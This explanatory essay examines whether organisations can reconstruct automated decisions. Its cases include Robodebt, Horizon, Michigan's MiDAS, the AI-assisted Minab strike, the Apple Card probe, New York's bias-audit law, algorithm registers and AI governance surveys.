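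Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which the person correctly reported earning nothing, so the system calculates a debt the person doesn't owe.

The calculation was easy to explain, but the record of whether the law allowed it was incomplete. A June 2014 minute setting out the scheme did not identify legislation as a barrier, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Later that year a second department, Social Services, obtained its own legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on. Human Services asked lawyers for advice three times in 2015 but, SBS reports, never explicitly asked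 whether averaging was lawful.

In February 2015 the minister received a brief warning that the Robodebt proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that it needed none and that the method of calculating overpayments would not change. An auditor who started from Cabinet's approval would have found a signed decision, a budget and a responsible minister, and could easily have concluded that the scheme was authorised. The trail in the mortgage example starts with the lender's written policy, but Robodebt went wrong one step earlier, when somebody should have checked that the law allowed the policy.

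Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the lack of a legal basis from coming to light, in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. This resembles the gap Hill describes, in which doubts drop out before an approver sees them, but the gap Hill describes can occur without bad faith.

People who challenged their debts won numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal to a level where a ruling would have become public. Neilson's (2023) *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that in September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful.

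The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021.

Holmes reconstructed most of this from emails, draft advice and briefs that had survived in the two departments. It took a royal commission nearly a year, with a budget that APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) puts at about A$30 million. Until then, nobody outside the departments had the power to compare the records.

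### Horizon's undisclosed records

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster, the branch's self-employed manager, responsible for it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon's figures.

Sub-postmasters needed records of remote access and system faults to defend themselves. Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and some of these could look as if somebody in the branch had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. Fujitsu also kept a Known Error Log, which the Post Office's lawyers dismissed as irrelevant during the civil case *Bates v Post Office*. It turned out to have thousands of entries. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that remote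 access was real and that bugs could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts.

Fujitsu also stored detailed audit data that an expert could have used to check a disputed shortfall. The Post Office's contract allowed it a limited number of extracts from this data each year unless it paid extra, and it prosecuted some people without obtaining the extracts. A lender whose vendor charges for old logs could also be tempted to do without them.

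In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office then began a weekly call to collect reports of Horizon problems. Within weeks Clarke advised it in writing to keep the minutes, after hearing of an instruction to shred them.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because of failures in investigation and disclosure. Parliament cleared most of the remaining convictions in a single Act in 2024, because reviewing them one by one would have taken years. Ministers accepted that the Act might also clear some guilty people.

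Sir Wyn Williams, the official inquiry's chair, was satisfied that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. That finding is in the first volume of his report, which covers the human impact and compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). For the rest of the report, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and said even that was unlikely.

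### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who offered computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption that computers work.

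In ordinary cases, the presumption that a computer was working correctly means prosecutors don't need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut it, and the organisation that runs the software usually has that evidence. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that the burden of proof should move to the prosecution, because sub-postmasters could not prove that Horizon was wrong.

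*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021) makes a less drastic proposal. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known bugs, security measures and audits. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if that disclosure raised doubts or was inadequate. This seems the better reform, because it would have given the defence the Known Error Log without requiring an expert in every shoplifting trial.

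The government's call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), has closed, but the law does not appear to have changed since. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the inquiry's first volume appeared in July 2025, describes the presumption as still existing. It also cites a software bug in the courts' administration that lost, overwrote or hid evidence.

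### Michigan's five error rates

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported and could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the claimant had not worked. It sent questionnaires to claimants it had flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

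A data-import fault often left MiDAS without the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told Michigan's unemployment agency to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) notes that poor notices also kept some people from appealing in time.

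The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives that figure for a review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015, so it does not describe all of them. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that it applied to findings the computer had made. Published figures for other groups of cases differ a good deal.

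| Group of fraud findings | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed, state audit of February 2016 | 92% |
| 22,427 findings by the computer alone, first review, 2016 | 93% |
| Cases re-examined by May 2017, from a group of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| 40,195 findings by the computer alone, final review, August 2017 | 85% |
| 22,589 findings with some staff involvement, final review | 44% |

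The third figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The appeal figure is a poor guide to the determinations that weren't appealed, as with the appeals against UnitedHealth's denials. A reversal also doesn't always mean the agency owed the person the money, because fraud requires intent and some people had made honest mistakes.

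The last two rows are the most useful for judging human review. Cases that staff had worked on were wrong about half as often as those the computer decided alone, but staff may have received different kinds of case, so their involvement may not explain the difference. Still, 44% of the cases staff worked on were wrong, so a note of "staff involvement" in a file was poor evidence that anyone had established fraud.

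Michigan could at least re-decide these cases, which suggests it still had much of the underlying information. It eventually reversed roughly 44,000 findings, some of them nearly four years old.

Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS all became public because they harmed thousands of people. Systems that work don't prompt such inquiries, so these reports can show how audit trails fail but not how often.

### What the suppliers could not see at Minab

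A military case from 2026 shows how little a supplier may know about how its product is used. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude, among other AI tools.

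Accounts of what went wrong conflict:

- Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.
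- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who say the site was probably on a list of targets built up over decades, which people would have reviewed before the strike.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange information.
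- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June, of Claude's role in the strike, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). He also said he thought a human had made the final decision, in line with the company's principle. The Next Web finds the two statements hard to reconcile. They are compatible if the second is a belief about the usual procedure, but by his own account Anthropic lacked the access needed to confirm that a human had made the final decision in this strike.

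The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until the findings are released, outsiders cannot determine what part Maven or Claude played.

Suppliers of civilian software can be in the same position. A vendor's contract may require a lender to have an underwriter make every final decision, but unless the lender shares its records, the vendor can't testify that an underwriter made them.

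### A bank that could explain its decisions

Goldman Sachs was able to reconstruct contested decisions for a regulator. In November 2019, customers complained on social media that the bank, which issued the Apple Card, had given women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021.

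The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women. When it reviewed individual complaints, it found that the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit scores, debts and income, and that these were consistent with the bank's lending policy. But it criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had made it hard for customers to get the explanations that the bank could give its regulator.

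This was easier than explaining the refused mortgage, because the applications were recent and a single bank made the decisions by applying a standard policy to structured data. The report is good evidence that a lender can recover the reasons for automated decisions, but it provides less evidence about whether the bank could have shown what a human reviewer examined.

### Looking for New York's bias audits

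Inspections can cover institutions that have had no scandal. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, makes such inspections fairly easy because it requires records that anyone can look for. Since July 2023, employers using a covered automated hiring tool have had to publish a summary of a recent independent bias audit and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

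Those figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that ignores the law and one that uses no such tool can have identical websites, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer neglected a duty or never had one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Zhao proved that logs have the same problem, since the same records fit two different histories.

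*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, covers the first two years of enforcement. It found that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these may not be actual violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, the gap suggests that an inspector's low count may depend more on the inspection than on the companies' compliance.

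### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Each record describes a tool's purpose, owner and data, and how people oversee it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that the register contained only 33 records in January 2025.

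The Netherlands provides a better test, because its national auditor compared the register with a separate count. For *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, of which about 5% were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The auditor's count also depended on what the organisations knew and chose to report, so the true share in the register could have been even lower.

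Even a complete register would not have shown a Michigan claimant which data MiDAS had failed to import, but it would have listed the system and the office responsible for it.

In 2022, the Court of Audit had taken a closer look at nine algorithms that Dutch agencies used. Three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses, including poor control over the algorithm's performance and inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate a national failure rate, but the auditor based its findings on evidence of the controls and not just on agencies' descriptions of them.

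### What firms tell surveyors

Surveys cover more organisations than inspectors can visit, but they rely on what those organisations report. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* in November 2024, using answers from 118 firms, three-quarters of which already used AI.

In the survey, 46% of firms reported only a "partial" understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a "complete" one. Firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. And 84% said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, which gives a supervisor a person to contact. But the survey did not test whether that person could produce the history of a single decision, such as a refused loan. It also predates most firms' use of AI agents.

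A survey of American health insurers, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in May 2025, has a similar limit. It covered 93 insurers in 16 states, of which 84% used AI or machine learning and 92% said they had governance principles modelled on the association's own. Insurers have a reason to tell their regulators that they follow the regulators' principles, and adopting principles takes little effort.

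*Beware the gap* (October 2024), a report by Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, covers 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. The regulator collected information from the firms and reviewed their policies. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. One used a credit-risk model that its own documents described as a "black box". The sample is small and the information dates from late 2023, but the finding about missing policies is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the regulator reviewed the policies itself.

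In 2025, ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,000 of them, and 28% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Professional bodies like ISACA survey individuals, who may not know what policies their employers have, so two employees of one company could give opposite answers. ISACA also sells training in AI governance, which gives it a commercial interest in a low figure.

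Vendors' surveys cover the most relevant questions but are the least trustworthy source. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities. Only 28% said their organisation could reliably trace an agent's actions back to a person in all its systems. An insurer or a court would ask a similar question. But people who chose to take a survey about agent security may be unusually worried about it, and the sponsor profits from that worry. The 28% also did not have to prove their answer, so the figure could be too high or too low.

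A more useful survey, which nobody seems to have published, would ask each firm to draw 25 past decisions at random, including some refusals, and retrieve the complete trail for each within a week. An outside auditor would then check a sample. This survey would cost far more than a questionnaire, and firms would have little reason to volunteer, so a supervisor would probably have to require it.
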